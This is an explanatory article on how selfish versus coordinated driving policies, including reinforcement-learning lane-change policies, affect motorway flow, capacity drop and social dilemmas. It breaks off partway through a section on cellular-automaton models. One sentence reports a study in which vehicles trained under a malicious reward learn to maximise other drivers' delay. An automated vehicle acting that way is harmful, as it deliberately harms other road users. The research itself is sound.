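# Selfish and Coordinated Learned Driving Policies: When Lane Changes That Help One Vehicle Reduce Traffic Flow

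## Traffic flow, lane changes and learned driving policies

A driving policy is the rule an automated vehicle uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. Engineers can write this rule by hand or have a computer find one by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A selfish policy serves only the speed, safety and comfort of its own vehicle, while a coordinated policy also takes other vehicles into account, through its goal or the information it receives.

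When a car in the middle lane of a busy three-lane motorway moves into a gap in a slightly faster lane, it arrives a few seconds sooner, but the car behind the gap brakes, and then so does the one behind that. Hou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact*, traced 228 lane changes of this kind on Japanese expressways. On average, each one disturbed between five and six following vehicles in the lane the car entered, for about 24 seconds. It is harder to say whether the road as a whole carries less traffic as a result.

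### Flow, density and speed

Flow, or throughput, is the number of vehicles that pass a point per hour. Density is the number of vehicles on a kilometre of lane. The University of Idaho's *Speed-Flow-Density Relationship* gives the equation that links them to average speed:

flow = density × speed

A lane with 20 vehicles per kilometre, all travelling at 100 km/h, carries 2,000 vehicles an hour. A lane's capacity is the most it can carry. The University of Idaho puts this at 2,400 cars an hour for an ideal freeway, which is level and has wide lanes, no lorries and drivers who know the road.

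Additional vehicles increase flow only up to a point, because drivers slow down as the gaps shrink. The curve of flow against density, called the fundamental diagram, rises to a peak at the critical density and then falls to zero at the jam density, where traffic stops. Maerivoet and De Moor (2008), in *Traffic Flow Theory*, put the jam density of a typical motorway at about 140 vehicles per kilometre of lane.

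In its simplest form, the curve of flow against density is a triangle. With the values in *A kinematic wave theory of lane-changing traffic flow* (Jin, 2018), flow peaks at about 25 vehicles per kilometre, where traffic still moves at 105 km/h and each lane carries 2,600 vehicles an hour. At twice that density, speed falls to 42 km/h and flow to 2,080 vehicles an hour, a fifth below the peak. Maerivoet and De Moor plot a year of camera data from a Belgian motorway, in which the points from free-flowing traffic lie close to a line but those from congested traffic form a broad cloud. A few researchers reject the single curve because of this scatter, though most accept it as a description of average behaviour.

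Lane changes can lower the flow-density curve. A vehicle changing lanes takes up room in both, so Jin counts it twice during the change. If vehicles spend a fraction ε of their travel time changing lanes, traffic moves at the speed normal for a density (1 + ε) times as high. Jin calculates ε for a 300-metre stretch just after two roads merge. Vehicles there make an average of half a lane change each, a change takes 2.5 seconds and driving the stretch takes 11.4 seconds, so ε is about 0.11. With ε rounded to 0.1, capacity falls by 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1 percent. Sparse traffic loses no flow, because vehicles are too far apart to slow each other down. The 9.1 percent figure is a calculation for merging traffic and depends on the assumption that a vehicle changing lanes counts as exactly two.

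### Metastable flow and the capacity drop

Near the peak of the curve, traffic can be both dense and fast. Engineers call such flow metastable, meaning that it persists through small disturbances but a larger one turns it into a jam.

Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) looked for this state with real cars in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*. Students drove identical cars round a 314-metre ring in an indoor baseball stadium in Nagoya, with a target speed of 30 km/h. Traffic ran smoothly with 25 cars and jammed with 32 to 34, although the ring had no bottleneck. With 28 to 30 cars, both smooth and jammed flow appeared at the same density. The threshold was between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre, compared with a critical density of about 25 on a real expressway. The two figures agree after adjusting for speed, because cars at 120 km/h need about three times the spacing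 of cars at 40 km/h. The data are fairly limited, partly because drivers were so cautious on the first day that the researchers kept only its warm-up sessions.

Even with only three cars at motorway speed, a small difference in braking can determine whether a disturbance dies away or persists. In *Connected Vehicle Experiments on Virtual Rings*, Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) sent an automated car down a straight road with two human drivers behind it, and programmed it to react to the last car as if that car were in front. At one controller setting, the disturbance died away after the last driver braked lightly, but when the same driver braked slightly harder, all three cars fell into a lasting cycle of speeding up and slowing down.

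In the physicist Boris Kerner's theory, which Maerivoet and De Moor summarise, a single lane change in dense traffic may be enough of a disturbance to start a breakdown. By contrast, the engineer Carlos Daganzo has suggested that the very high flows just before a breakdown may be statistical flukes, produced by platoons of tightly packed cars.

Once a queue has formed at a bottleneck, less traffic gets through than before, a loss engineers call the capacity drop. *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop* (Jin, Gan and Lebacque, 2013) puts it at around 10 percent and sometimes as much as 20. *Capacity drop accounting for microscopic vehicle interaction effects* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that report drops of 3 to 18 percent, and attributes the loss mainly to voids, the unused spaces that open ahead of vehicles that are slow to accelerate.

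Suppose that a lane can carry 2,300 vehicles an hour and that 2,200 arrive. Traffic flows freely. If a queue then forms and the lane's maximum outflow drops by 10 percent to 2,070, the queue grows by 130 vehicles an hour until demand eases. Free flow returns only when density has fallen well below the level at which the queue formed. A lane change that starts such a queue therefore delays other drivers by far more than the few seconds of braking directly behind it.

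### Lane changes that a driver can forgo

A lane change is mandatory when a vehicle must leave a lane that ends ahead or reach the correct lane for its exit. A discretionary lane change is one the vehicle could skip and still follow its route. *Development of Simulation-based Lane Change Control System for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes discretionary changes as serving only the driver's advantage, and notes that traffic managers cannot reduce the number of mandatory ones. *MultiCruise* (2021) takes a broader view of discretionary changes, including fuel economy and road throughput among the motives. Discretionary changes matter most here because a driving policy can choose whether to make them.

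### How a vehicle learns when to change lanes

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called a reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that earn more reward. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, used this method to train cars on a simulated three-lane ring road one kilometre long. Nearly all research on learned lane changing uses simulators like theirs.

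Each of their cars observes its own position, speed and lane, along with the position, speed, lane and type of every vehicle within 100 metres. It has three possible actions: move left, move right or stay. A standard car-following formula controls the distance to the vehicle ahead, so the car learns nothing except when to change lanes. The reward at each step is

R = w₁ × (own speed) − w₂ × (1 if the car changes lane, otherwise 0)

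where w₁ and w₂ are weights that the designers choose. The policy is whatever mapping from observations to actions comes out of the training.

A car that cared only about the next instant would never accept the penalty for changing lanes, so the program has to estimate long-run value. It keeps a figure Q(s, a) for the total future reward that it expects after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After every step it corrects that figure:

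Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. There are far too many situations to list in a table, so a neural network estimates Q. Early in training the cars act at random, and later they nearly always take the action with the highest estimate. Chen and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes for each traffic scenario, and the policies settled after about 1,500.

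As an invented example, let w₁ be 1, the lane-change penalty 3 and γ 0.9, with one decision per second. A car that stays in its lane at 20 metres per second has an expected return of 20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200. If it moves to a lane where it can do 22, its reward is 20 − 3 = 17 in the first second and 22 in every second after that, for a return of 17 + 0.9 × 220 = 215, so it changes lanes. Slowing a driver behind by 5 metres per second for the next ten seconds would not change either return. The penalty discourages constant weaving, which helps other traffic somewhat, but it is the same size whether the lane change makes no cars brake or ten.

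Learning becomes more complicated when many vehicles learn at once, a setting called multi-agent reinforcement learning. If only one vehicle is learning, the rest of the traffic follows fixed rules, so an action that worked early in training will still work later. With many learners, each vehicle has to drive among others whose policies are still changing. A gap that was easy to take early in training may later have three cars heading for it. The learners can settle into a stable pattern, but that pattern is not guaranteed to be good for the group.

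Vehicles that share a policy can still have separate goals. Chen and colleagues assumed that their automated cars came from one company and gave them all the same neural network, but each car's reward depended only on its own speed and lane changes. The learning method works with any aim a designer can express as a number. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025), a study of vehicles that learn which route to take, compares six kinds of reward, including selfish, altruistic and malicious ones. Under a malicious reward, a vehicle can learn to maximise the delay of others.

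### User optimum and system optimum

Transport researchers have long distinguished between a user optimum, in which no vehicle can gain by changing only its own behaviour, and a system optimum, in which the total delay over all vehicles is as low as possible. The standard examples come from route choice, where the arithmetic is simple.

In a simple example, 1,000 drivers choose between two roads. The wide road always takes 20 minutes. The narrow road takes 10 minutes plus one more for every 100 drivers on it. Drivers keep switching to the narrow road as long as it is quicker, until all 1,000 are on it and it also takes 20 minutes. This is a user optimum, because nobody can gain by switching, and the total travel time is 20,000 minutes. If only 500 drivers took the narrow road, they would need 15 minutes each and the others 20, for a total of 17,500. This split is the system optimum, but it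 is unstable among selfish drivers because any driver on the wide road could save almost five minutes by switching.

The gap between the two states arises because drivers do not experience the delay they cause others. With 500 drivers on the narrow road, one more driver would spend 15 minutes there and add about 5 minutes of delay in total across the others. Economists call the sum, 20 minutes, the marginal cost of the trip. The wide road also takes 20 minutes, so drivers who counted the marginal cost would have no reason to switch to the narrow road. Selfish drivers switch because they consider only their own 15 minutes. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) includes marginal costs in the training of route-choosing vehicles, using a small network with a short road that lacks priority and a slightly longer one that has it.

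### The prisoner's dilemma and the tragedy of the commons

Lane changing can have the same structure on a smaller scale. Suppose two drivers share a dense stretch of road, and a lane change by either one saves that driver 4 seconds and delays the other by 6. The table shows how many seconds each driver gains or loses.

| | B stays in lane | B changes lane |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays in lane** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −6, B: +4 |
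| **A changes lane** | A: +4, B: −6 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Changing lanes saves A 4 seconds whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore change, and each loses 2 seconds compared with both staying in lane. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which staying in lane counts as cooperating and changing counts as defecting. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) treats the lane changer and the vehicle behind it in the new lane as the two players and aims to build such payoff tables empirically.

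A motorway has many more than two drivers. The many-player version is the tragedy of the commons, named after a shared pasture on which each herder gains by adding an animal while all the herders share the cost of the lost grass. Road space is the pasture here. Let each of N drivers gain b seconds from a lane change that costs the others c seconds in total. A driver who changes while m others do so ends up with

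b − c × m / (N − 1)

and a driver who stays ends up with the same amount less b. Changing always pays. If everyone changes, each driver gets b − c, which is a loss whenever c is larger than b. With 100 drivers and the figures from the table, each lane change costs every other driver 0.06 seconds. Nobody would notice that, and it still leaves everyone 2 seconds behind once all have done it. The pasture comparison fits dense traffic better than light traffic: a road normally recovers within seconds of a lane change, but a queue and its capacity drop can outlast the rush hour.

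This depends on c being larger than b, and c varies with the traffic. On an almost empty road, c is close to zero. It can also be negative, in which case the lane change helps everyone. Jin points out that vehicles moving from a crowded lane to an emptier one even out the lanes, which can raise the capacity of the whole road. Han and colleagues cite evidence that flow may rise briefly when a vehicle enters a lane at about the speed of the traffic already in it, because drivers accept shorter gaps for a while.

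The Japanese measurements are also mixed. Hou and colleagues added up the distance that following vehicles lost or gained relative to the vehicle leading their lane. On average, followers in the new lane lost a combined 10.8 metres, while those in the old lane, who now had more room, gained 4.7. The net loss of 6.1 metres per lane change has a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 20.9 metres to a gain of 9.8, and it excludes any gain to the lane changer. Safety worsened. The share of time spent closing on the vehicle ahead fast enough to hit it within 4.5 seconds, summed over the affected followers in both lanes, rose by 6.6 percentage points, with an interval from 1.7 to 11.9. On this evidence, an average discretionary lane change may not delay the following traffic at all, so the argument that selfish lane changing reduces flow has to rely on the particular conditions in which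 c exceeds b.

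## How one lane change helps its driver and delays the vehicles behind

A lane change does the most harm when the new lane is faster than the old one and has no room to spare. *Lane-changing in traffic streams* (Laval and Daganzo, 2006) attributes the harm to limited acceleration. A car that enters a faster lane needs time to reach that lane's speed, and a gap opens in front of it as the traffic ahead pulls away.

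### The length of a void

Suppose that a car moves from a lane travelling at speed v₀ into one travelling at speed v, and that it accelerates at a constant rate a. It needs T = (v − v₀)/a seconds to match the new lane. During that time the car ahead covers a distance of vT, while the entering car covers only v₀T + aT²/2. The gap between them therefore grows by

vT − v₀T − aT²/2 = (v − v₀)² / (2a)

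For example, a car that moves from a lane travelling at 15 metres per second into one travelling at 25 (90 km/h), and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, needs 10 seconds to match the new lane's speed. In that time the car ahead travels 250 metres and the entering car 200, which leaves a void of 50 metres. Traffic at 25 metres per second takes 2 seconds to cover that distance. A lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour passes one vehicle every 2 seconds, so about one fewer vehicle gets through.

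The length of the void is proportional to the square of the speed difference, so small differences leave short voids. If the old lane were moving at 20 metres per second, the void would be 12.5 metres long. A lorry that accelerates half as fast as the car leaves a void twice as long. A driver who cuts in close behind the car ahead wastes less space than the formula gives, because part of the space that opens up is ordinary following distance.

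### From a void to a loss of flow

Besides creating the void, the car takes up a place in its new lane, equal to about 2 seconds of flow at 1,800 vehicles an hour, and frees one in its old lane. If the drivers behind close up, the two places roughly cancel out across the whole road, leaving the void as the net loss.

Whether that loss lowers the flow depends on how closely the vehicles behind follow one another. Suppose the new lane carries 900 vehicles an hour, one every 4 seconds, and drivers will follow each other 2 seconds apart. A car enters midway between two others. The first driver behind it loses 2 seconds to the void, but the second was 4 seconds behind the first and can close to 2, so loses no time.

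In a full lane, vehicles are already 2 seconds apart and can't close up to recover lost time, so every vehicle behind the void runs 2 seconds late until a break in the traffic absorbs the delay. The driver who changed lanes covers the next kilometre in 42 seconds instead of 67, saving 25. The followers' combined delay exceeds that saving once thirteen of them have lost 2 seconds each, which takes 26 seconds in a full lane. If the lane stays full for ten minutes, 300 drivers lose ten minutes in total. The calculation is crude, since it assumes that both lanes hold their speeds and that nobody else changes lanes, but it shows how a change that clearly helps one driver can delay the others by more than it saves.

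To test the idea on whole roads, Laval and Daganzo (2004), in *Multi-Lane Hybrid Traffic Flow Model*, simulated each lane as a separate stream of traffic. Drivers in the model want to change lanes only when the next lane is faster. The share who want to move in any given second is

(speed of next lane − speed of own lane) / (free-flow speed × τ)

with τ set at 3 seconds. If the next lane is faster by a fifth of the free-flow speed, one driver in 15 wants to move each second. The available room in the next lane limits how many can. Each car that moves becomes a temporary obstruction, which the vehicles behind cannot pass within that lane and which accelerates as a typical car would. In effect, these simulated drivers follow a selfish policy.

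On a simulated three-lane road that loses a lane, flow fell from 2,890 to 2,656 vehicles an hour after a queue formed, a drop of about 8 percent. Measurements taken over six weekdays at similar sites on the M4 near London and I-494 in Minneapolis showed drops of 6 to 12 percent. With the same settings, Laval and Daganzo also reproduced experiments in which a slow obstruction travelled along a freeway at a controlled speed. Above about 30 miles per hour, a faster obstruction lets more traffic past. In the model, this happens because the speed difference between lanes is smaller, which leaves smaller voids.

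### Where voids last

The void ahead of an entering car moves with the traffic. It shrinks if the vehicles ahead of it slow down, and it disappears if another vehicle moves into it. Both are more likely in the middle of a queue than at its front. A slowdown near the front passes back through the queue as a wave, which delays the vehicle ahead of the void and lets the entering car catch up. Leclercq, Knoop and colleagues (2016), in *Capacity drops at merges*, report that including these encounters between waves and voids in the formula raises the calculated capacity of a merge by 15 to 20 percent. Adding up every void at its full length would therefore considerably overstate the lost capacity.

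Lane changes reduce outflow most when they happen close to the downstream end of a bottleneck, where little road remains in which to close the void. *Capacity-drop at extended bottlenecks* (2018) uses algebra and simulation to reach this conclusion for merges, exits and weaving sections, where some vehicles join the road as others leave it. In a weaving section, the loss is smallest when vehicles join downstream of where others leave, because they can take the places just freed, and largest when the order is reversed. In Laval and Daganzo's simulations, speed differences between lanes are also greatest near the bottleneck, so voids start out longer there. Beyond a certain distance upstream, lane changes have no effect on the outflow.

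Leclercq and colleagues distinguish the effects of mandatory and discretionary lane changes at a merge. Vehicles from the ramp have to enter the nearest lane, and when there are too many of them, that lane slows down. Drivers already in it then move over to escape. In their account, these selfish changes spread the loss of capacity across the road because drivers enter a faster lane at low speed. Discretionary changes further downstream do much less harm because drivers make them at higher speeds and can use gaps that others have left.

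### Voids without lane changes

Slow acceleration can leave a void in traffic even when everyone stays in lane. Han and colleagues filmed two busy road sections in Nanjing with drones and looked for drivers who were late to speed up after braking. In one platoon, two drivers started to accelerate 3.5 and 4.2 seconds later than a standard car-following model would predict, and large voids opened ahead of both. The researchers call such vehicles hesitant and treat hesitation as a temporary state that any driver may enter. An aggressive lane change or sudden braking by the car ahead can cause it. A lane change may therefore reduce flow by making another driver hesitate, even if the car that changed lanes leaves hardly any void itself.

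Hattori and Wada (2025), in *A Second Order Model of Capacity Drop at Expressway Lane-Drop Bottlenecks*, treat lane changing and slow acceleration as the two main competing explanations of the capacity drop. In their model, slow acceleration alone can cause the drop. They simulated a road that narrows from two lanes to one over 100 metres, with lane-changing disturbances set to zero. The outflow settled 26 percent below capacity when vehicles could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, and 52 percent below when the limit was 0.2. Losses on real roads are typically about 10 percent. The simulated losses are much larger partly because the lane ends so abruptly; when it tapers over a kilometre, the loss is about 7 percent. The model is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on real roads, but it does show that a capacity drop alone doesn't prove that lane changes caused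 it.

### What cameras recorded at a merge

In *Increasing the capacity of an isolated merge by metering its on-ramp*, Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad (2005) studied lane changes during a real capacity drop at a freeway merge in San Diego. They filmed the merge, counted vehicles from the video, and controlled the ramp meter, a traffic light that limits how many vehicles may enter from the ramp.

A second report, *On-Ramp Metering Experiments to Increase Freeway Merge Capacity* (Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad, 2005), describes traffic at a merge on the morning of 21 October 2003. The merge was discharging 9,600 vehicles an hour across all lanes as a queue grew in the shoulder lane, next to the ramp. At 6:16 the queue reached 16 vehicles, drivers began to change lanes much more often to get round it, and the outflow fell to 8,700 vehicles an hour, a loss of about 9 percent. At 6:21 the researchers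 cut the ramp inflow from 740 vehicles an hour to 400. Lane changing dropped at once, and the queue had cleared by 6:33. When they let more vehicles in again at 6:37, the outflow returned to 9,600. Four minutes later the shoulder lane again held more than 16 vehicles, lane changing surged, and the outflow fell to 8,750.

The same threshold of 16 vehicles preceded the drop on other days, which makes coincidence unlikely. It is still hard to say how much of the loss came from the lane changes, because the queue formed first and drivers changed lanes in response to it. Metering then reduced the inflow, the queue and the lane changing together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Hattori and Wada quote the San Diego researchers' own caution that "lane changing alone might not explain the capacity drop". The recoveries in the first round of experiments lasted 13 minutes at most, and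 the later tests of automatic metering yielded only two usable mornings.

Laval, Cassidy and Daganzo (2007), in *Impacts of Lane Changes at Merge Bottlenecks*, tested whether voids could explain the traffic recorded on camera. Their simulation reproduced the number of lane changes, the capacity drop and the recovery under metering, and they had to calibrate only one of the model's four parameters. This is good evidence for the mechanism. A model based on hesitant drivers might also fit the outflow but would not by itself predict the surge in lane changes.

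### Lane changes that relieve congestion

The same kind of lane change can also keep traffic moving. Patire and Cassidy (2011), in *Lane changing patterns of bane and benefit*, studied a three-lane uphill expressway where slowdowns occurred from time to time in the median and centre lanes. Early in the rush hour, the shoulder lane was fairly empty, and drivers moved into it to escape the slowdowns. This took vehicles out of the crowded lanes and let traffic there recover quickly.

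Later in the rush, the shoulder lane filled up. Drivers kept moving into it for the same reason as before, but now they forced the vehicles there to brake. The slowdowns spread to the other lanes until a queue covered all three, and the outflow dropped by 4 to 11 percent. This account relies on detailed vehicle tracks from eleven cameras on a single day, though road sensors recorded the same broad pattern on many other days.

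The drivers' motives were the same in both periods, but the amount of traffic in the lane they were entering had changed. A driving policy that compares only the speeds of the two lanes would have changed lanes in both cases, helping traffic in the first period and harming it in the second. A ban on discretionary lane changes would have avoided the harm but also prevented the helpful lane changes.

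### MOBIL and the politeness factor

A simple way to make a driver weigh some of this harm is to include the neighbours' gains and losses in the lane-changing rule. *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL* (Treiber and Kesting, 2009) describes the best-known version, MOBIL ("Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes"). It measures how well a vehicle is doing by its acceleration, because a driver with open road ahead can accelerate and one with too little room has to brake.

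For each vehicle, a car-following formula calculates the acceleration with and without the lane change. The difference is that vehicle's gain, which may be negative. The driver changes lanes if

own gain + p × (gain of new follower + gain of old follower) > threshold

The new follower is the vehicle that will be directly behind in the new lane, and the old follower is the one directly behind now. The politeness factor p sets how much their gains count. At p = 0 the driver is purely selfish, and at p = 1 a follower's gain counts as much as the driver's own. Simulations typically use values between 0 and 0.5. The threshold, often 0.2 metres per second squared, stops drivers from changing lanes for a trivial advantage.

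A separate safety condition, which applies even at p = 0, forbids any lane change that would make the new follower brake harder than a set limit, commonly 4 metres per second squared. A selfish MOBIL driver therefore does not move into a gap that is plainly too small, but it will make the driver behind brake firmly for a small gain of its own.

Suppose a lane change would raise the driver's own acceleration by 0.5 metres per second squared. The new follower would lose 1.1 and the old follower, with more room ahead, would gain 0.3, so together they would lose 0.8. With p = 0, the left side of the rule is 0.5, which exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the driver changes lanes. With p = 0.5, the left side is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1, so the driver stays in the current lane. The decision switches at p = 0.375.

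Politeness can also cause a lane change. Suppose a slow driver has nothing to gain from moving over, but doing so would let a faster driver close behind gain 0.6 without disadvantaging anyone. With p = 0.5, the left side of the rule is 0.3 and the slow driver makes way. For a selfish driver it is zero, so that driver stays in the lane. Treiber and Kesting list this as one use of the politeness factor, along with preventing changes that help the driver only marginally and disadvantage others.

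The rule has two limitations that matter in dense traffic. It includes only the two immediate followers, whereas the lane changes that Hou and colleagues measured in Japan disturbed between five and six vehicles in the new lane. It also evaluates their accelerations at a single instant. Adding the third and fourth vehicles to the formula would not help much, because they have not yet begun to brake when the driver decides. The void in the example at the start of this section takes 10 seconds to open, and the delay it causes depends on how many tightly spaced vehicles are still to come, which cannot be determined from current accelerations. Even a MOBIL driver with p = 1 therefore considers only two followers, not the rest of the traffic. The rule nevertheless needs little computation and is easy to interpret, and researchers use it as a baseline for newer methods such as the information-sharing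 system FORESEE.

### Lane changing as a game between two drivers

MOBIL treats the new follower as someone who simply reacts. In practice that driver also makes a choice, either to ease off and let the other car in or to close the gap. Ji and Levinson, in *Estimating the Social Gap with A Game Theory Model of Lane Changing*, model the encounter as a game. The driver who wants to move can change lanes or stay, and the driver in the other lane can give way or refuse. Each combination has a cost for each driver:

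cost = γ × crash probability × crash cost + (1 − γ) × value of time × extra time

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of safety against time. The crash probability rises as the time to collision gets shorter, that is, the time the two cars would take to touch if they kept their present speeds. The crash cost depends on the energy that the cars would lose if they collided and stuck together, which is

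½ × m₁m₂(v₁ − v₂)² / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and v₁ and v₂ their speeds. For the 1,725-kilogram SUV and 1,528-kilogram sedan in the study, a speed difference of 5 metres per second gives about 10 kilojoules, and a difference of 7 gives about 20. Ji and Levinson used crash records to turn such energies into probabilities of injury, and published cost estimates to turn injuries into dollars. They valued time at 25 dollars an hour.

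They then compared selfish drivers, who settle on a Nash equilibrium (the equivalent of a user optimum), with cooperative drivers, who choose whatever gives the pair the lowest total cost. A social dilemma exists where the selfish choice saves one driver money but raises the pair's total cost.

Ji and Levinson tested the selfish version of the model against 744 real lane changes from a 45-minute recording of the southbound US-101 in June 2005. It overstated drivers' selfishness, predicting that nearly everyone who wanted to change lanes would press ahead and almost nobody in the other lane would give way. The recorded drivers pressed ahead about 74 percent of the time and gave way about 12 percent of the time. On a scale where 1 means a completely wrong prediction, the average error was 0.27 for drivers changing lanes and 0.30 for those in the other lane. The data lacked much of what the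 model needs, so Ji and Levinson had to assume that every driver valued time and safety alike and that every crash would cause serious injury. They describe the resulting findings as stylised.

In their main test, the sedan travels at 20 metres per second and wants to move into the lane of the SUV, which is doing 15. The outcome depends on how far ahead the SUV is when the game starts:

| Distance between the cars | Selfish drivers | Compared with cooperation |
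|---|---|---|
| 15 to 19.2 m | Neither has a clear best choice, so both act unpredictably | Total cost much higher |
| 19.2 to 22.8 m | Aggressive driving lowers the aggressor's own cost | Total cost higher: a social dilemma |
| 22.8 to 30 m | The sedan changes lanes and the SUV does not give way | Same choices, same cost |

The dilemma thus occurs only within a band less than 4 metres wide. When there is more room, above that band, driving that looks aggressive is also best for the pair, because the time saved outweighs the small crash risk.

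Ji and Levinson use the term "social gap" for the extra cost of selfish behaviour within the band. The gap is at most $0.0031 per manoeuvre, equivalent to 0.45 seconds of time valued at $25 an hour. When the sedan travels at 22 metres per second instead of 20, the largest gap falls to $0.0018 because the manoeuvre ends sooner, but behaviour is unpredictable over a wider range of distances. They suggest either charging drivers for inappropriate lane changes in congestion or programming automated vehicles to account for the social gap.

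The estimate of a third of a cent leaves out most of what this section has described. The game has only two players, so it doesn't count the delay to the vehicles behind them. The sedan is also faster than the lane it wants to enter, so it would not leave the kind of void that Laval and Daganzo describe. Ji and Levinson leave the opposite case, in which a slower car enters ahead of a faster one, for future work. Their estimate is best read as the monetary cost of the crash risk and lost time to two drivers in a brief conflict over one gap.

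### Payoffs estimated from recorded traffic

The payoffs in that game come from assumptions about injuries and the value of time. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, published in December 2025, derives them from observed behaviour instead. It uses 7,636 lane changes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Waymo's automated cars recorded in several US cities. The automated car changed lanes in 533 cases and was directly behind the lane-changing vehicle in the new lane in 1,706. The other 5,397 involved two human drivers.

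The researchers sorted the vehicles by how they moved into two groups, which they call cooperative and defective. Defective lane changers crossed over in 3.6 seconds on average, at a sharper angle, and were 1.4 metres per second faster afterwards. Cooperative ones took 4.6 seconds and ended up slightly slower than before. Cooperative followers slowed down by 5 metres per second on average, while defective followers sped up by 1.5. Automated cars cooperated more often than human drivers, both when changing lanes (69 percent against 58) and when following (33 percent against 26).

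When these averages are weighted by group size, lane changers gained about 0.5 metres per second on average and followers lost about 0.3. But followers' results varied widely, with 28 percent slowing sharply and most of the rest speeding up. Traffic lights and queues ahead also affect these speeds, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the lane changes.

To get from behaviour to payoffs, the researchers assumed that drivers tend to choose the better option but make mistakes. The probability that a driver cooperates is

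1 / (1 + exp(−λ × (utility of cooperating − utility of defecting)))

where the utilities depend on the speeds, gaps and accelerations just before the lane change. The number λ measures how consistently a driver picks the better option: at λ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. The estimate for human lane changers facing another human is 1.23, and for automated ones 1.82. If cooperating is better by one unit of utility, the humans do it 77 percent of the time and the automated cars 86 percent.

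Each lane change then has its own payoff table, which the researchers could use to check whether the lane change was a social dilemma. They required mutual cooperation to be better than mutual defection, cooperating with a defector, and an even mix of exploiting the other driver and being exploited. They also required a reason to defect, either greed (defecting against a cooperator is better than cooperating with one) or fear (cooperating with a defector is worse than defecting too). A prisoner's dilemma involves both. A stag hunt involves only fear, so a driver prefers to cooperate if the other one will, and a game of chicken involves only greed.

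| Type of game | From the lane changer's side | From the follower's side |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85 | 381 |
| Stag hunt | 180 | 413 |
| Chicken | 4 | 54 |
| No social dilemma | 7,367 | 6,788 |

Of the 7,636 lane changes, about 4 percent were dilemmas for the driver who moved and 11 percent for the driver behind. Only 33 were dilemmas for both drivers, and both faced a prisoner's dilemma in just one. These results for pairs of real drivers do not rule out a dilemma among many vehicles.

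The percentages have several limitations. The utilities come from the drivers' own choices, so a driver who brakes hard to let someone in may appear to have preferred doing so. The sample contains only completed lane changes, so it omits attempts that a follower blocked, which are the most likely to involve a conflict. It also covers only speeds below 25 metres per second, on mostly urban roads. The researchers warn of inaccuracies in the Waymo data and present the study mainly as a method.

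They then simulated how cooperation might develop if such encounters recurred. Four hundred vehicles occupied a grid of 20 by 20 cells, each either a cooperator or a defector. In every round the vehicles played a game with payoffs from one of the recorded lane changes, then tended to copy a more successful neighbour of their own type, human-driven or automated. Overall cooperation rose at every share of automated vehicles tested, and it rose further when each vehicle interacted with more neighbours. Because the data contain no encounters between two automated cars, the researchers assumed that such cars treat each other as they treat human drivers.

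The result depends heavily on imitation. A vehicle in the simulation can compare its payoff with a neighbour's and adopt the neighbour's strategy, so successful strategies spread through the group. A car trained by reinforcement learning to maximise its own speed learns from its own reward instead.

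## At which densities selfish lane changing becomes a social dilemma

Traffic recordings cover only the densities that occurred, and researchers can't keep every driver on a motorway in lane to measure the effect. A simulation can hold the density fixed and compare the same road with and without lane changes. Most studies of lane changing as a dilemma among many drivers simulate traffic as a cellular automaton, and many come from Jun Tanimoto's group at Kyushu University in Japan. The simulated drivers represent people and follow hand-written rules, not learned policies.

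### How a cellular automaton models traffic

A cellular automaton divides the road into cells, each of which is empty or holds one car, and moves the cars in time steps. Density is the share of cells that hold a car, from 0 on an empty road to 1 when every cell is full. Speed is a whole number of cells per step, usually from 0 to 5.

The best-known version is the Nagel-Schreckenberg model, which Simão and Wardil (2020), in *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers*, use to study overtaking. In each step, every car

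1. speeds up by one, unless it is already at top speed;
2. slows down, if necessary, to the number of empty cells ahead of it;
3. slows down by one more with probability p;
4. moves forward by its speed.

For example, a car at speed 4 with three empty cells ahead first speeds up to 5, then slows to 3 to avoid the car in front, and may drop to 2 at random. This random slowing can force the car behind to brake too, and a jam can grow from that without any obstacle on the road.

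If p is zero, all cars can drive at top speed up to a density of 1/6, because each needs its own cell and five empty ones ahead. Flow is then 5 times the density. Above 1/6, each car moves as many cells as it has free in front, so the total distance covered in a step equals the number of empty cells, and flow is 1 minus the density. This gives the triangular curve described earlier, with a peak of 5/6, or about 0.83 cars per step.

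Tanimoto's group uses a more elaborate version in which stopped cars are slow to start again, drivers take account of the second car ahead, and random braking depends on the gap and on the speed of the car in front. *Analytic studies on social dilemma structures observed in urban traffic flow* (Kukida, 2018) describes the slow start as the most effective known way to reproduce metastable flow.

### How researchers read a game from the traffic

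Each simulated driver is either a cooperator or a defector. In the basic studies, cooperators never change lanes, and defectors do so whenever it helps them. The researchers fix the share of cooperators, run the traffic until it settles, and measure each group's average speed as the private payoff and total flow as the payoff to society. They repeat this with shares of cooperators ranging from zero to 100%.

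If defectors are faster at every share, cooperators always have a reason to switch, and the selfish equilibrium is a road full of defectors. Whether this is a dilemma depends on the flow. If flow is highest when everyone cooperates, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. If flow is highest when everyone defects, private and common interests agree. Kukida measures the strength of a dilemma as

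η = (highest flow − flow at the selfish equilibrium) / highest flow

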